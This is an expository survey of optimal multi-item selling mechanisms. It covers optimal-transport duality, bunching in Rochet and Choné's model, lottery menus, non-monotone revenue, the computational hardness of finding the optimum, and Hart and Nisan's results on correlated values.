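Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, use the same method to prove that the two-item menu is optimal. They match positive weight with negative weight and measure the distance between each matched pair of types as the difference in x₁ plus the difference in x₂. A buyer's gain cannot differ between the two types by more than this distance, so the total distance is an upper bound on revenue.

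In the strip where buyers take only item one, the weight on the right edge spreads leftward over a width of 1/3, moving 1/6 on average. The strip for item two works the same way, and the two strips together contribute about 0.065.

The region where buyers take both items takes three steps:

- They move the weight on the top edge straight down by up to 1/3, until it has filled the part of the region where item two is worth more than 2/3.
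- They move the weight on the right edge, between heights 0.195 and 2/3, leftward by up to 1/3.
- The weight on the rest of the right edge goes down and to the left into the remaining triangle, where both values are below 2/3 but their total is above 0.862. It travels about 0.81 on average.

These moves contribute about 0.484. The region where buyers take nothing contributes at most zero, because its weight is negative. The total is 0.549, equal to the menu's revenue, so no mechanism, with or without lotteries, earns more.

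Finding the minimum-cost matching is an *optimal transport* problem, which means moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this minimum cost equals the best mechanism's revenue for any number of items, under mild conditions on the distribution. Every optimal mechanism can therefore be proved optimal in this way.

In general, one can also rearrange the weights before matching them, by moving positive weight to higher types or spreading it out around the same average. Neither change lowers the weighted total of a nondecreasing convex function. With one item and an irregular distribution, spreading the weight is the same as Myerson's ironing. The running example does not need this step, but some other uniform distributions do. If one value is uniform on [4,16] and the other on [4,7], a method that ignores convexity gives a revenue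 figure higher than any mechanism can earn.

A matching also shows which lies the seller has to guard against. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2024) uses the version of this method for finitely many types. When weight flows from one type to another, the first type is indifferent between telling the truth and posing as the second.

### Products with adjustable features

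Rochet and Philippe Choné had used convex gains in 1998 for a related problem. Their seller can make a product with any amounts y₁ and y₂ of two features, at a cost of (y₁² + y₂²)/2, and a buyer of type x values it at x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. If the seller knew the buyer's type, she would choose amounts equal to x₁ and x₂. Her profit is again a function of the buyer's gain u, whose slopes are now the amounts of the two features that the buyer gets. Because each additional unit of a feature costs more than the last, Rochet and Choné could use ordinary first-order conditions. Daskalakis and colleagues could not, since in their problem the first unit of an item costs nothing and a second unit is impossible.

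Rochet and Choné found that the optimal seller *bunches* buyers, selling the same product to different types. In their main example, types (x₁, x₂) are uniform on the square [a, a + 1]², which two lines of constant x₁ + x₂ divide into three regions. Buyers with the lowest totals buy nothing. In the middle region, all buyers with the same total buy the same product, which has equal amounts of both features. In the top region, each type buys a different product.

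McCann and Zhang (2023) proved that solution wrong in *Comment on "Ironing, sweeping, and multidimensional screening"*. The upper line meets the left edge of the square at a height of a + 0.816. Rochet and Choné's own conditions require the slope of u in the upward direction to be a at that point and a + 1 at the top edge. The slope can't rise faster than 3 per unit of distance between the two, and they are only 0.184 apart, so it rises by at most 0.55, less than the required 1.

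McCann and Zhang corrected the solution by adding two more regions, one on each side of the diagonal, which earlier computer simulations had suggested. Buyers there also share products, but the product depends on which feature they prefer. Borrowing terms from work on taxation, McCann and Zhang call this *targeted* bunching and the kind that Rochet and Choné found *blunt* bunching. Their paper *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023) showed that any convex function satisfying the corrected equations is the unique optimum.

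McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, worked out how the pattern changes with a. When a = 0, the seller bunches only the buyers she excludes. For small positive a, only targeted bunching occurs. Blunt bunching is certainly present once a reaches about 4.1. They attribute its absence at low a to a buyers' market, in which the seller serves fewer customers but caters more closely to their tastes.

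This picture still depends on an assumption about how smooth u is at the edges of the square. McCann and colleagues claimed to have proved it, but in October 2026 they reported a gap in the proof and counterexamples on some triangles. They still expect the assumption to hold on squares.

### Where exact solutions exist

Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias found the optimal menu for up to six uniform items. The price depends only on how many items the buyer takes. With m items, a single item is priced at m/(m + 1), by the same balance of weights that gave 2/3 for two items. The other prices are roots of polynomials whose degree can be as high as the number of items. They conjectured that the same construction is optimal for any number of uniform items, but Deb knew of no solution beyond six as of August 2026.

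A small change in the distribution can change the form of the menu. Suppose both values are uniform on [c, c + 1] instead of [0, 1]. Deb reports Gregory Pavlov's 2011 result that for c between 0 and about 0.077, the seller should replace the single-item offers with lotteries that give one item for certain and the other with a probability that rises with c. For larger c, the best menu offers only the bundle, at a price of (4c + √(4c² + 6))/3. When blunt bunching occurs, Rochet and Choné's seller excludes buyers whose values total less than this same amount.

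Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for any number of uniform items, pure bundling becomes optimal once c is large enough. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou extended this to any independent values with finitely many possible levels. But for any fixed c, pure bundling stops being optimal once there are enough items, even though it then captures almost all of the buyer's value.

Three items with values on [0,1] show why. The weights are now −4 inside the cube and +1 on each upper face, and buyers who refuse the bundle must have a total weight of −1. If the bundle costs 1 or less, these buyers fill at most a sixth of the cube, so their weight is no lower than −2/3. If it costs more than 1, the seller turns away buyers who value one item at nearly 1 and the others at almost nothing, and she could sell them that item at a high price without losing many bundle sales.

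The optimal mechanism is simpler when item values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Giannakopoulos proved in *Bounding the Optimal Revenue of Selling Multiple Goods* (2014) that pure bundling is then optimal for any number of items.

For two items with a symmetric distribution, Chen and Gui's method first finds a threshold for each value x₁ of item one, which is the price of item two at which the weights directly above x₁ cancel. With uniform values, this threshold is always 2/3. If the threshold never falls as x₁ rises, the seller needs no lotteries, under a mild further condition. If it falls along a curve, she may need an infinitely long menu.

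They also let the pair be worth k(x₁ + x₂), where k is below 1 for substitutes and above 1 for complements. With uniform values, the seller should offer only single items when k = 1/2, the pair and lotteries that include one item for certain when k is slightly above 1, and only the pair when k = 2.

Another group of results assumes that the seller can rank buyers, so that a higher type values every set of items more. These results do not require a buyer's values to be additive across items, but they do not cover the running example, whose types have no such order.

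Suppose an app has an add-on that is worthless without it. Half of buyers value the app at 4 and the pair at 10, and the other half value the pair at 18. A seller who offers only the pair charges 10 and earns 10 per buyer. She could instead offer the app alone for 4 and charge more for the pair. If the high-value buyers value the app at 9, they would gain 5 by buying it alone, so the pair can cost at most 13 and revenue falls to 8.5 per buyer. If they value the app at 5, they would gain 1 by buying it alone, so the pair can cost 17 and revenue rises to 10.5 per buyer.

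In the first case, the app is a larger share of the pair's value for high-value buyers (1/2) than for the others (2/5). Nima Haghpanah and Jason Hartline proved in 2021 that pure bundling is optimal if, for every smaller set of items, the set's share of the full bundle's value never falls as the full bundle's value rises.

Soheil Ghili's *A Characterization for Optimal Bundling of Products with Non-Additive Values* (2021) gives a test based on sales volume that works only when the seller can rank buyers. Under that condition, pure bundling is optimal if and only if the grand bundle would sell to at least as many buyers as any other set of items, when each set is offered alone at its own best price. The running example passes this test, since the bundle would sell to two-thirds of buyers and a single item to half, but pure bundling is not optimal there because the buyers cannot be ranked.

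Frank Yang's *The Simple Economics of Optimal Bundling* (2022) uses the same sales volumes to show when a seller should offer tiers, each including everything in the tier below. The seller first discards any set of items that sells no more than some larger set containing it. If the remaining sets form such tiers, they are the optimal menu.

*Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) gives conditions under which one menu is optimal for every distribution of ranked buyers. The seller then needs the distribution only to set the prices, as she does with one item.

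Sellers also price by quantity, as when a television provider charges by the number of channels and lets the customer pick them. The running example's optimal menu has this form. In *Optimally Selling Heterogeneous Objects by Quantity*, Chen (2026) finds conditions under which pricing by quantity is optimal for any number of items. He ranks a buyer's values and considers the gaps between adjacent ones. If the information rent for each gap does not depend on the other gaps, the seller can find a cutoff for each gap separately, much as Myerson did for one value, and add the cutoffs to get prices.

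The running example fails this condition because the gap between the two values can't exceed 1 minus the smaller value. The condition does hold if the two values are exponential with mean 1 and never differ by more than 1/2. The optimal menu then charges 1/2 for one item and 1 for both, which is the same as selling each item separately for 1/2.

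## Two items with other distributions: lotteries, falling revenue and hard computation

The optimal menu in the running example has three offers and no lottery, and its prices follow from a short calculation. With other distributions, the optimal mechanism for two items may require lotteries, earn less when buyers value the items more, or be hard to compute. None of these problems arises in Myerson's solution for one item.

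### A lottery that beats every price

In an example by Hart and Reny, the buyer's values for the two items are (1,0), (0,2) or (3,3), each with probability 1/3. The seller would like to collect 1, 2 and 6 from these types, but type (3,3) can pose as either of the others.

Without lotteries, the seller can earn at most 7/3 on average. She earns this if she offers item one for 1 and item two for 2. Type (3,3) can then gain 2 by buying item one alone, so the pair can cost at most 4, and average revenue is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 7/3. She earns the same if she stops selling item one on its own. Type (3,3) can then gain only 1 by buying item two alone, so the pair can cost 5, but type (1,0) buys nothing, and average revenue is (0 + 2 + 5)/3 = 7/3.

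Now the seller adds a 50% chance of getting item one, at a price of 1/2, to the second menu. The table shows what each type would gain from each offer.

| Type | Half chance of item one, for 1/2 | Item two, for 2 | Both items, for 5 | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0 | −2 | −4 | 1/2 |
| (0,2) | −1/2 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

As before, an indifferent buyer takes the more expensive offer. Type (1,0) now pays 1/2 instead of nothing and the other types pay the same as before, so average revenue rises to 5/2. Under the first menu, type (3,3) could gain 2 by posing as (1,0). The lottery reduces that gain to 1, so the seller can raise the price of the pair from 4 to 5.

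A short calculation shows why the best chance is one half. Let type (1,0) get item one with probability a and pay a, and let type (0,2) get item two with probability b and pay 2b. Type (3,3) could gain 2a by posing as the first or b by posing as the second, so she pays at most 6 minus the larger of 2a and b. The three payments add up to

a + 2b + 6 − max(2a, b).

Raising b to 1 always helps, because each unit of b adds 2 and costs at most 1. The total is then a + 8 − max(2a, 1), which rises from 7 at a = 0 to 7.5 at a = 1/2, then falls back to 7 at a = 1. Because of item two, the seller has to leave type (3,3) a gain of 1 in any case, so offering item one with probability up to 1/2 costs her nothing.

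With one item, adding a lottery cannot earn more than the best posted price, because a menu with a lottery earns only the average of what several posted prices would earn. If the seller drops the lottery, she can charge higher types more. In the two-item example, dropping the lottery does not let her raise any other price, because type (3,3) would still be tempted to buy item two.

The values in this example are correlated, but lotteries can also be optimal when values are independent. In another of Hart and Reny's examples, each item is independently worth 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The unique optimal menu offers a 50% chance of either item for 1, or both items for 4. It earns 61/18, about 3.39, while the best menu without lotteries charges 2 for each item and earns 3.33. Lotteries are also optimal for some continuous distributions with independent values. When item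 one's value is uniform on [4,16] and item two's on [4,7], Daskalakis and colleagues found that the optimal menu offers both items for 12, or item two plus a 50% chance of item one for 8.

The gains in these examples are modest, about 7% with the three types and less than 2% in the other two cases. With correlated values, the loss from avoiding lotteries can be arbitrarily large, as the next section shows.

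Hart and Reny report a remark by the game theorist Robert Aumann that the surprise is not that randomizing can help a seller with two items, but that it never helps a seller with one. The seller moves first, by announcing a menu, and in many games the first mover does better by randomizing.

### Menus with infinitely many offers

One lottery is sometimes too few. Daskalakis and colleagues solved the case in which the two values are independent and each has density 2(1 − x) on [0,1], so that low values are more likely than high ones. The optimal menu offers the pair for about 0.5535. It also has offers for a buyer who cares almost entirely about one item. If her value x for item one is below about 0.062, she can buy item two for certain together with a chance of item one equal to

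2/(4 − 5x)², at a price of (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x) + 2x/(4 − 5x)².

As x goes from 0 to 0.062, the chance rises from 0.125 to 0.147 and the price from 0.5 to 0.5007. Each x in that range has its own offer, and there is a matching set of offers with the two items swapped.

The weights that solved the running example explain why. With density 2(1 − x), the top and right edges of the square carry no weight, because the density is zero there, and the weight inside the square varies. The value of item two above which the weights cancel therefore changes from a constant 2/3 to (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x), where x is the value of item one. This threshold falls at an increasing rate as x rises.

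A buyer exactly on this curve gains nothing from buying. Neither does a second buyer on the curve who values item one slightly more and item two slightly less. The second buyer receives item two for certain, so her extra expected value from item one must exactly offset the full drop in her value for item two. The chance of receiving item one must therefore equal the steepness of the curve at that point. The steepness is different at every point, so every point needs a different lottery. A menu with finitely many offers would produce a boundary made of straight pieces.

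Daskalakis and colleagues proved that every optimal mechanism gives each type the same gain as this one, so no shorter menu does equally well. The extra offers add very little revenue, though. Only about 6% of buyers choose a lottery. The full menu earns about 0.3311 on average, while the best single price for the pair, about 0.55, earns 0.3309. *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017) studies how long a menu must be to come close to the optimum.

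Some distributions have no optimal mechanism, not even one with an infinite menu. Suppose a single item is worth t or more with probability 1/(t + 1), for every t ≥ 0. A price of p gives expected revenue p/(p + 1), which rises toward 1 as p increases but never reaches it, so no price is optimal. The buyer's average value here is infinite. Hart and Nisan (2026), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, proved that an optimal mechanism exists for any number of items whenever the average values are finite.

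### Higher values, lower revenue

An upward shift in the buyer's distribution never hurts a seller with one item, but it can hurt a seller with two.

The effect is easiest to see when the buyer can use only one of the items. Suppose her values are (1,1) or (1,3) with equal probability. The seller charges 1 for item one and 3 for item two, and earns 2 on average. Now suppose the second type's value for item one rises to 2. At the old prices she would switch to item one and gain 1. To keep selling her item two, the seller has to cut its price to 2, and average revenue falls to 1.5. Hart and Reny simplified this from an example that William Adams and Janet Yellen published in 1977.

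It is harder for an increase in values to reduce revenue when the buyer is additive, because the seller can respond by selling her both items. But Hart and Reny found a case in which revenue falls. The optimal menu, both before and after the increase, is item one for 1, item two for 2 and both for 4.

| Type | Share before | Share after | She buys | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | Item one | 1 |
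| (1,2) | 1/4 | 1/6 | Item two | 2 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 1/12 | Item one | 1 |
| (2,3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Both | 4 |

The only change is that a third of the buyers of type (1,2) now value item one at 2 instead of 1. Buying item one at a price of 1 now gives them a surplus of 1, while buying item two at a price of 2 gives them none, so they switch to item one. Average revenue falls from 2.75 to about 2.67.

Any change that recovers the lost money loses more elsewhere. Raising the price of item one to 2 would stop the switching but drive away the quarter of buyers who have type (1,1). Cutting the price of the pair to 3 would persuade type (2,2) to buy both, but the half of buyers who already pay 4 for the pair would then pay only 3. Hart and Reny proved that no other menu, with or without lotteries, earns more. They took a weighted sum of six of the conditions that a truthful and individually rational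 mechanism must satisfy, which gave an upper bound on revenue equal to what this menu earns.

Some buyers' values stay the same in this example, but revenue can also fall when every buyer's values rise. Adding 0.01 to every buyer's value for each item raises the optimal revenue by at most 0.02. If the buyers change as in the table and also value each item at 0.01 more, every buyer values both items more than before, but the seller earns at most 2.69 instead of 2.75.

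Hart and Reny also showed that no upward shift in the buyer's values can reduce revenue if the optimal menu for the original distribution has no lotteries and its prices depend only on the number of items. The same holds if the menu's prices are *submodular*, which for two items without lotteries means that the pair costs no more than the two items bought separately. The running example meets both conditions, so its revenue of 0.549 cannot fall when values rise. The menu in the table meets neither, because it prices the two items differently and charges 4 for the pair, although the items cost 3 in total when bought separately. Adding the same amounts to every type's values, or multiplying every type's values by the same factors of 1 or more, also never reduces revenue.

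Optimal revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise, even if the two items are independent and identically distributed, but the only such drop in Hart and Reny's paper is tiny. In their example, each item is worth 10, 46, 47, 80 or 100, and moving a probability of 1/9,000 from 10 to 13 lowers the optimal revenue from 69.47145 to 69.47126. The optimal menu after the change has eleven outcomes and needs lotteries.

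A seller who uses only menus in which a buyer with higher values never pays less can lose almost all of the optimal revenue. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan (2022) showed in *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* that, with two items, such a menu earns at most twice as much as the best bundle price and at most twice as much as the best separate prices. For some correlated distributions, even these upper bounds are a negligible share of the optimal revenue, so the seller can earn a substantial share only with a menu on which buyers with higher values sometimes pay less.

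### How hard it is to find the best menu

If the buyer has finitely many types, the seller's problem is a *linear program*, meaning that she maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are each type's payment and chances of getting the items, and the limits come from truthfulness and individual rationality. Computers solve linear programs quickly, and Hart and Reny found their eleven-outcome menu this way.

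The number of types makes the problem difficult. If each of 30 items can have two values, the seller can describe the distribution with 90 numbers (two values and a probability for each item), but the buyer has more than a billion possible types. The question is whether a faster method can avoid listing them all, as Myerson's does by treating each buyer separately.

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2012), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, showed that finding the revenue-maximizing mechanism is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), even for one additive buyer whose values for the items are independent and each take one of two possible amounts. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the subsets of a list of whole numbers that add up to no more than a given target. Checking one subset is easy, but a list of 30 numbers has about a billion subsets. A problem is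 #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so a fast method for a #P-hard problem would also solve the better-known NP problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

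The proof uses the weights again. Daskalakis and colleagues construct sales in which only one type has positive weight, the buyer with the higher value for every item. This weight flows to the other types in order of distance, nearest first, until it runs out. Types closer than the stopping point gain something from the sale, and the rest gain nothing. Whether a certain type gets a certain item depends on which side of the stopping point that type lies. The probabilities can be chosen so that the weight runs out at, for example, the millionth type, and anyone who knows the optimal mechanism can then tell whether the type in question is among the nearest million. Repeating this with other stopping points gives the type's exact rank, and finding that rank amounts to counting subsets with small sums. Changing the format of the sale does not avoid the difficulty, because any format that maximizes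 revenue, including haggling and multi-stage auctions, must end with the same allocation.

Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* that the best menu without lotteries is also #P-hard to find, even if the seller knows in advance that this menu consists of a price for each item and one discounted price for the grand bundle. It is also #P-hard to tell whether separate prices are optimal, or whether selling only the bundle is.

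Chen and colleagues showed that when items are identically distributed and have only two possible values, one price per item and a discounted bundle price are optimal among all mechanisms, and the prices are easy to compute. This menu may not be optimal when the distributions differ. If one item is worth 1 or 2 and the other 1 or 3, with each value equally likely, the best menu offers both items for 4, or item one with a half chance of item two for 2.5.

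### Two bundle prices that hide a count

Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, found that identical distributions no longer help when the number of possible values is part of the input and so can grow with the number of items. Their proof starts from a tie between two prices for the grand bundle.

Suppose each of two items is independently worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The bundle always sells at a price of 3, which earns 3. At a price of 4 it sells unless both values are low, which happens a quarter of the time, so this price also earns 3 on average. In general, with m items, each independently worth a with probability p and a + 1 otherwise, the bundle prices ma and ma + 1 earn the same if ma = 1/pᵐ − 1. In that case, no mechanism earns more than these two prices.

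Next, Liu and colleagues add some very rare values in between, such as 1.99 and 2.01. The lower price still sells to everyone. Among buyers who have only in-between values, the higher price sells to types (1.99, 2.01), (2.01, 1.99) and (2.01, 2.01), whose totals reach 4, but not to type (1.99, 1.99). The advantage of the higher price therefore depends on how many combinations of in-between values add up to at least that price. Two items with two such values give four combinations, but 30 items give over a billion, and counting those that reach the price is as hard as counting subset sums.

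Adjusting a and p slightly can make the higher price better exactly when the count exceeds a chosen number c. A method that finds the optimal menu would therefore determine whether the count exceeds c, and a binary search over c would give the count itself.

They also have to rule out every other menu, including those with lotteries. On the original two values, a menu loses revenue in proportion to how far it departs from the two bundle prices and random mixtures of them. It could recover some of this loss from buyers with in-between values, but they are too rare to make up all of it, so the better of the two bundle prices is optimal.

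The optimal menu here is a single price, and the seller knows the two candidates, but deciding between them is hard. For the density 2(1 − x), the optimal menu is infinite, but a one-line formula describes it. *Mechanism Design via Optimal Transport* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2015) also gives an example of a sale that requires a continuum of lotteries but whose solution is easy to compute.

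### What the hardness results leave open

All these proofs concern the exact optimum. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, the two prices start from a tie, and the in-between values that break it are very rare, so a seller who picked the wrong price would lose almost nothing. Daskalakis and colleagues see their result as a justification for approximation, which computer scientists had already used heavily for selling several items without proof that it was necessary.

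With one buyer, computing the optimal mechanism can be hard only when there are many items. Two items with 100 possible values each give 10,000 buyer types, and for a fixed number of items the linear program grows only as a fixed power of the number of values. With several buyers, even two items can be hard if the mechanism must be truthful in dominant strategies.

When the items are identically distributed, hard cases also need many possible values. The seller only has to track how many items have each value, not which ones. For 30 items with two possible values each, this reduces about a billion types to 31 cases. Liu and colleagues credit Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg with turning this symmetry into a general method, which is fast for any fixed number of possible values.

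The hardness results are also worst-case results. The distributions constructed to prove them lack the regular structure of the uniform and exponential cases with known solutions, and proving that some distributions are intractable does not show whether a seller is likely to face one.

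## Two items with correlated values: when simple menus earn a vanishing share

In the two-item examples so far, lotteries raised the seller's revenue by a few percent. When the values of the two items are correlated, lotteries can raise it by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the seller knows the joint distribution exactly. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) found an unbounded gap for a buyer who wants only one of four or more items. For two items, it bounded the gap in a special case, showing that lotteries that always deliver one item or the other earn at most three times as much as the best prices.

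Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, showed that for an additive buyer and two items, given any positive share, there is a distribution with values between 0 and 1 for which the best menu without lotteries earns less than that share of REV. If values have no upper limit, there is a distribution for which the best menu without lotteries earns 1 and REV is infinite. The same is true of menus with lotteries if the number of offers is limited.

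### Menu size and the bundle price

Hart and Nisan call the number of offers on a menu, not counting the option to buy nothing, its *menu size*. A menu with m offers never earns more than m times BREV, the revenue from the best bundle price. Suppose one of its offers costs 5 and a tenth of buyers choose it. Each of them values the two items together at 5 or more, so the bundle alone at a price of 5 would sell to at least a tenth of buyers and earn at least as much as that offer. The same is true of every offer, and adding up the m offers gives the bound.

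With two items, a menu without lotteries has at most three offers, so it earns at most 3 times BREV (the exact limit is 2.5). A menu of three lotteries also earns at most 3 times BREV. To show that every short menu can earn only a tiny share of the optimal revenue, it is therefore enough to find a distribution for which some long menu earns a huge multiple of BREV.

### A sequence of rising types

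Hart and Nisan's construction uses a distribution that limits revenue from selling the bundle. Each buyer type values the bundle far more than the previous type does, and if a type values it at v, a fraction 1/v of buyers value it at v or more. No bundle price then earns more than 1 per buyer on average. The seller designs a separate offer for each type. The table applies the construction to five types.

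| Offer | Price | Type who takes it | Value of both items | Share of buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item one | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 90% | 0.900 |
| Item two | 10 | (0, 10) | 10 | 9.75% | 0.975 |
| Item one, half chance of item two | 100 | (200, 200) | 400 | 0.233% | 0.233 |
| Item two, half chance of item one | 1,000 | (2000, 4000) | 6,000 | 0.014% | 0.142 |
| Both items | 10,000 | (20000, 20000) | 40,000 | 0.0025% | 0.250 |

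The menu earns 2.5 on average, and selling only the bundle earns 1. The best menu without lotteries charges 1 for item one, 10 for item two and 20,001 for both, and earns about 2.38.

Each price depends on how much more the buyer values the new offer than the cheaper ones. For type (200, 200), item one with a half chance of item two is worth 300, or three quarters of the value of both items, while a single item is worth half. The difference is a quarter of 400, so the seller can charge 100. The buyer then gains 200 from this offer and at most 199 from a single item. For type (2000, 4000), the new offer is worth 5/6 of the value of both items and the best cheaper offer is worth 2/3, so the seller can charge a sixth of 6,000, or 1,000.

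The offer's *gap* is this difference as a fraction of the value of both items. A type who values the bundle at v pays v times the gap, and roughly one buyer in v has that type, so each offer adds about its gap to average revenue. The gaps in the table are 1, 1, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4, which sum to 2⅔. The menu earns slightly less than this because its prices rise only tenfold at each step, and with hundredfold steps it would earn 2.65.

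With one item, the gaps can never add up to more than 1, because each is a step up in the chance of getting that item. With two items they can add up to any amount, and a simplified version of Hart and Nisan's argument shows why. Each lottery is a point in the unit square whose coordinates are the chances of getting each item. The construction uses lotteries placed along K quarter-circles centered at (0, 0), with radii spaced 1/K apart. Each lottery is sold to a type whose two values are in the same proportion as the lottery's two chances.

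For that type, a lottery on the same circle at an angle θ from her own is worth cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 times as much as her own. An angle of about 1/√K is enough for a gap of about 1/K, so each circle has room for about √K lotteries. Up to a constant factor, the total over K circles is K × √K × 1/K = √K, which grows without limit as K increases. Hart and Nisan space their circles ever closer together, so that a single infinite sequence of lotteries has an infinite total.

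A short menu cannot follow this sequence because types who share an offer pay the same price. If one type's price is ten times another's, giving both the same offer loses either 90% of the higher type's payment or all of the lower type's. If the gaps add up to 1,000, a menu of ten offers earns at most about 1% of the optimum.

Hart and Nisan proved that a menu of m offers can earn at least on the order of m^(1/7) times BREV. They doubt that 1/7 is the best possible exponent.

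### Is menu size the right measure?

Hart and Nisan acknowledge that menu size is a crude measure of complexity. A seller who prices 30 items separately sets only 30 prices, but the buyer can choose among more than a billion sets of items. They therefore also consider a second measure, which counts only the basic offers that the buyer may combine. Under this measure, separate pricing of 30 items has size 30, and the revenue from a menu of size m is still at most m times BREV.

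Menu size determines how much communication a mechanism requires. Hart and Nisan cite a result by Moshe Babaioff, Yannai Gonczarowski and Nisan that the number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the menu size, so a buyer needs about ten bits to pick one of 1,000 offers.

### What the gap requires

A large gap requires a very wide range of values. Suppose each item is worth between L and H, where L is above zero. The bundle sells at a price t with probability at most BREV/t, or that price would earn more than BREV. Adding up these probabilities over all t shows that the average value of the bundle is at most BREV × (1 + ln(H/L)), and no mechanism can earn more than this average. So if every item's value lies between 1 and 1,000, selling the bundle at its best price earns more than an eighth of the optimum.

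Hart and Nisan's simplest explicit menu, a grid of m lotteries, guarantees more than ½ ln m − 1 times BREV. Guaranteeing ten times BREV takes about 3.6 billion lotteries, each priced about 60,000 times as high as the one before.

They also proved that when values lie between L and H, a fairly short menu earns close to the optimal revenue. For two items and any fixed accuracy, the number of offers it needs grows only with the square of log(H/L). The proof rounds the prices and probabilities in an optimal menu to a limited number of levels. It also cuts every price by a small percentage, which takes more money off expensive offers, so rounding does not push buyers toward much cheaper ones.

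The seller must also be able to limit each buyer to one purchase. The menu in the table charges 10,000 for both items, but a buyer who could take two offers would get them for 11. Briest and colleagues proved that if a buyer who wants one of n items may buy any number of lotteries, lotteries can beat item prices by at most a factor of order log n. Psomas, Schvartzman and Weinberg report a similar result for additive buyers with correlated values in *On Infinite Separations Between Simple and Optimal Mechanisms* (2022). When a buyer can return to the menu, selling each item separately comes within a factor of order log k of the best mechanism for k items.

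### How fragile is the optimum?

The optimal menu also depends on exact knowledge of the joint distribution. Che and Zhong (2022), in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, call the form of optimal lotteries "highly sensitive to the distribution" of values. For example, if the buyers listed as (2000, 4000) actually valued item two at 3,700, they would prefer the offer priced at 100 to the one meant for them, priced at 1,000. Average revenue would fall to about 2.37, slightly less than the 2.38 that the best menu without lotteries would still earn.

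But the seller can protect herself against an error of this size by charging 900 for that offer instead of 1,000. These buyers then take it whether they value item two at 3,700 or at 4,000, and the menu earns about 2.49. Hart and Nisan observe that any distribution close to theirs has a similar gap, and they deny that their results are "knife-edge or pathological".

Psomas, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of Multi-Item Auctions with Correlated Values*, were more sceptical. They considered the distributions too carefully built to resemble real markets, and studied what happens when random noise disturbs the buyer's values. The answer depends on the noise:

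- If each value rises by its own random percentage, up to some limit below 50%, an infinite gap can survive. A buyer of type (1000, 1) still cares almost only about item one.
- If each value rises by a random percentage of the buyer's higher value, the gap is always finite. With noise of up to 10%, the same buyer may now value item two at anything from 1 to 101.

In the second model, the bundle price earns at least a share of the optimal revenue proportional to the size of the noise. The lotteries work by distinguishing buyers whose two values have slightly different ratios, and the noise blurs those ratios. A modest gap between the bundle price's revenue and the optimum requires only a few distinct ratios and can survive a little noise, but a larger gap requires finer distinctions.

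A buyer's value for one item may vary with her value for another. As evidence, Psomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay more for a CD when a sweater on sale beside it cost $80 than when the sweater cost $10.

In 2022, Psomas and colleagues showed that whenever REV/BREV is large, the distribution has the structure that Hart and Nisan used. For any distribution, some sequence of its types has gaps that add up to at least a ninth of REV/BREV. Correlation alone therefore does not make REV/BREV large. If every buyer values item two at half her value for item one, the values are perfectly correlated, but their ratio is the same for every buyer and a single bundle price is optimal.

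Simple prices always earn a fixed share of the optimum when item values are independent. Values in real markets are normally correlated, however, so a seller cannot assume independence to rule out a large gap between simple prices and the optimum. *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* (Chawla, Malec and Sivan, 2010) showed that this gap stays small when the correlation between items is limited. Hart and Nisan's theorem shows that no simple menu guarantees a fixed share of the optimum for every correlated distribution, but it leaves open how often a seller would face a distribution where simple menus do badly. Separate prices do better in a different problem, where the seller does not know the correlation.

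### A seller who controls what the buyer learns

Hart and Nisan assume that the buyer knows her own values. In practice, sellers often influence what buyers know, as when a travel site hides a hotel's name until the customer has paid. Cai, Li and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure*, let the seller choose both the menu and what the buyer learns before she picks from it.

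For an additive buyer this makes the problem trivial. The seller reveals nothing and charges the average value of the bundle, which is about 4.66 for the distribution in the table. A buyer who knows only the distribution accepts, so the seller collects the entire expected value of the items, although nine buyers in ten then find that their items are worth only 1.

A buyer who wants just one item needs to learn which one suits her. Cai and colleagues study this case with a simplified form of Hart and Nisan's construction, which has evenly spaced directions, rapidly growing values and two items that play symmetric roles. The seller tells the buyer only which item she prefers, and sells either item at the average value of a buyer's favourite. The buyer always accepts, so the seller again collects the full value. A long menu of lotteries is necessary only when the buyer also knows how strongly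 she prefers her favourite.

Cai and colleagues proved that charging the same price for every item can earn at least half the buyer's average value for her favourite item, and so at least half of what any mechanism could earn, for any number of items and any correlation. The seller gives the buyer a list of items that is certain to include her favourite, which lets the seller mix buyers who would pay little with buyers who would pay a lot. Let p be the highest price at which some way of assigning these lists leads every buyer to buy.

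The proof divides the items by their average value to the buyers who like them best. Items with an average below p contribute at most p to the average value of a buyer's favourite item. The others also contribute at most p, because otherwise the seller could mix in more low-value buyers and raise the price. The average value of a favourite is therefore at most 2p, and the seller earns p.

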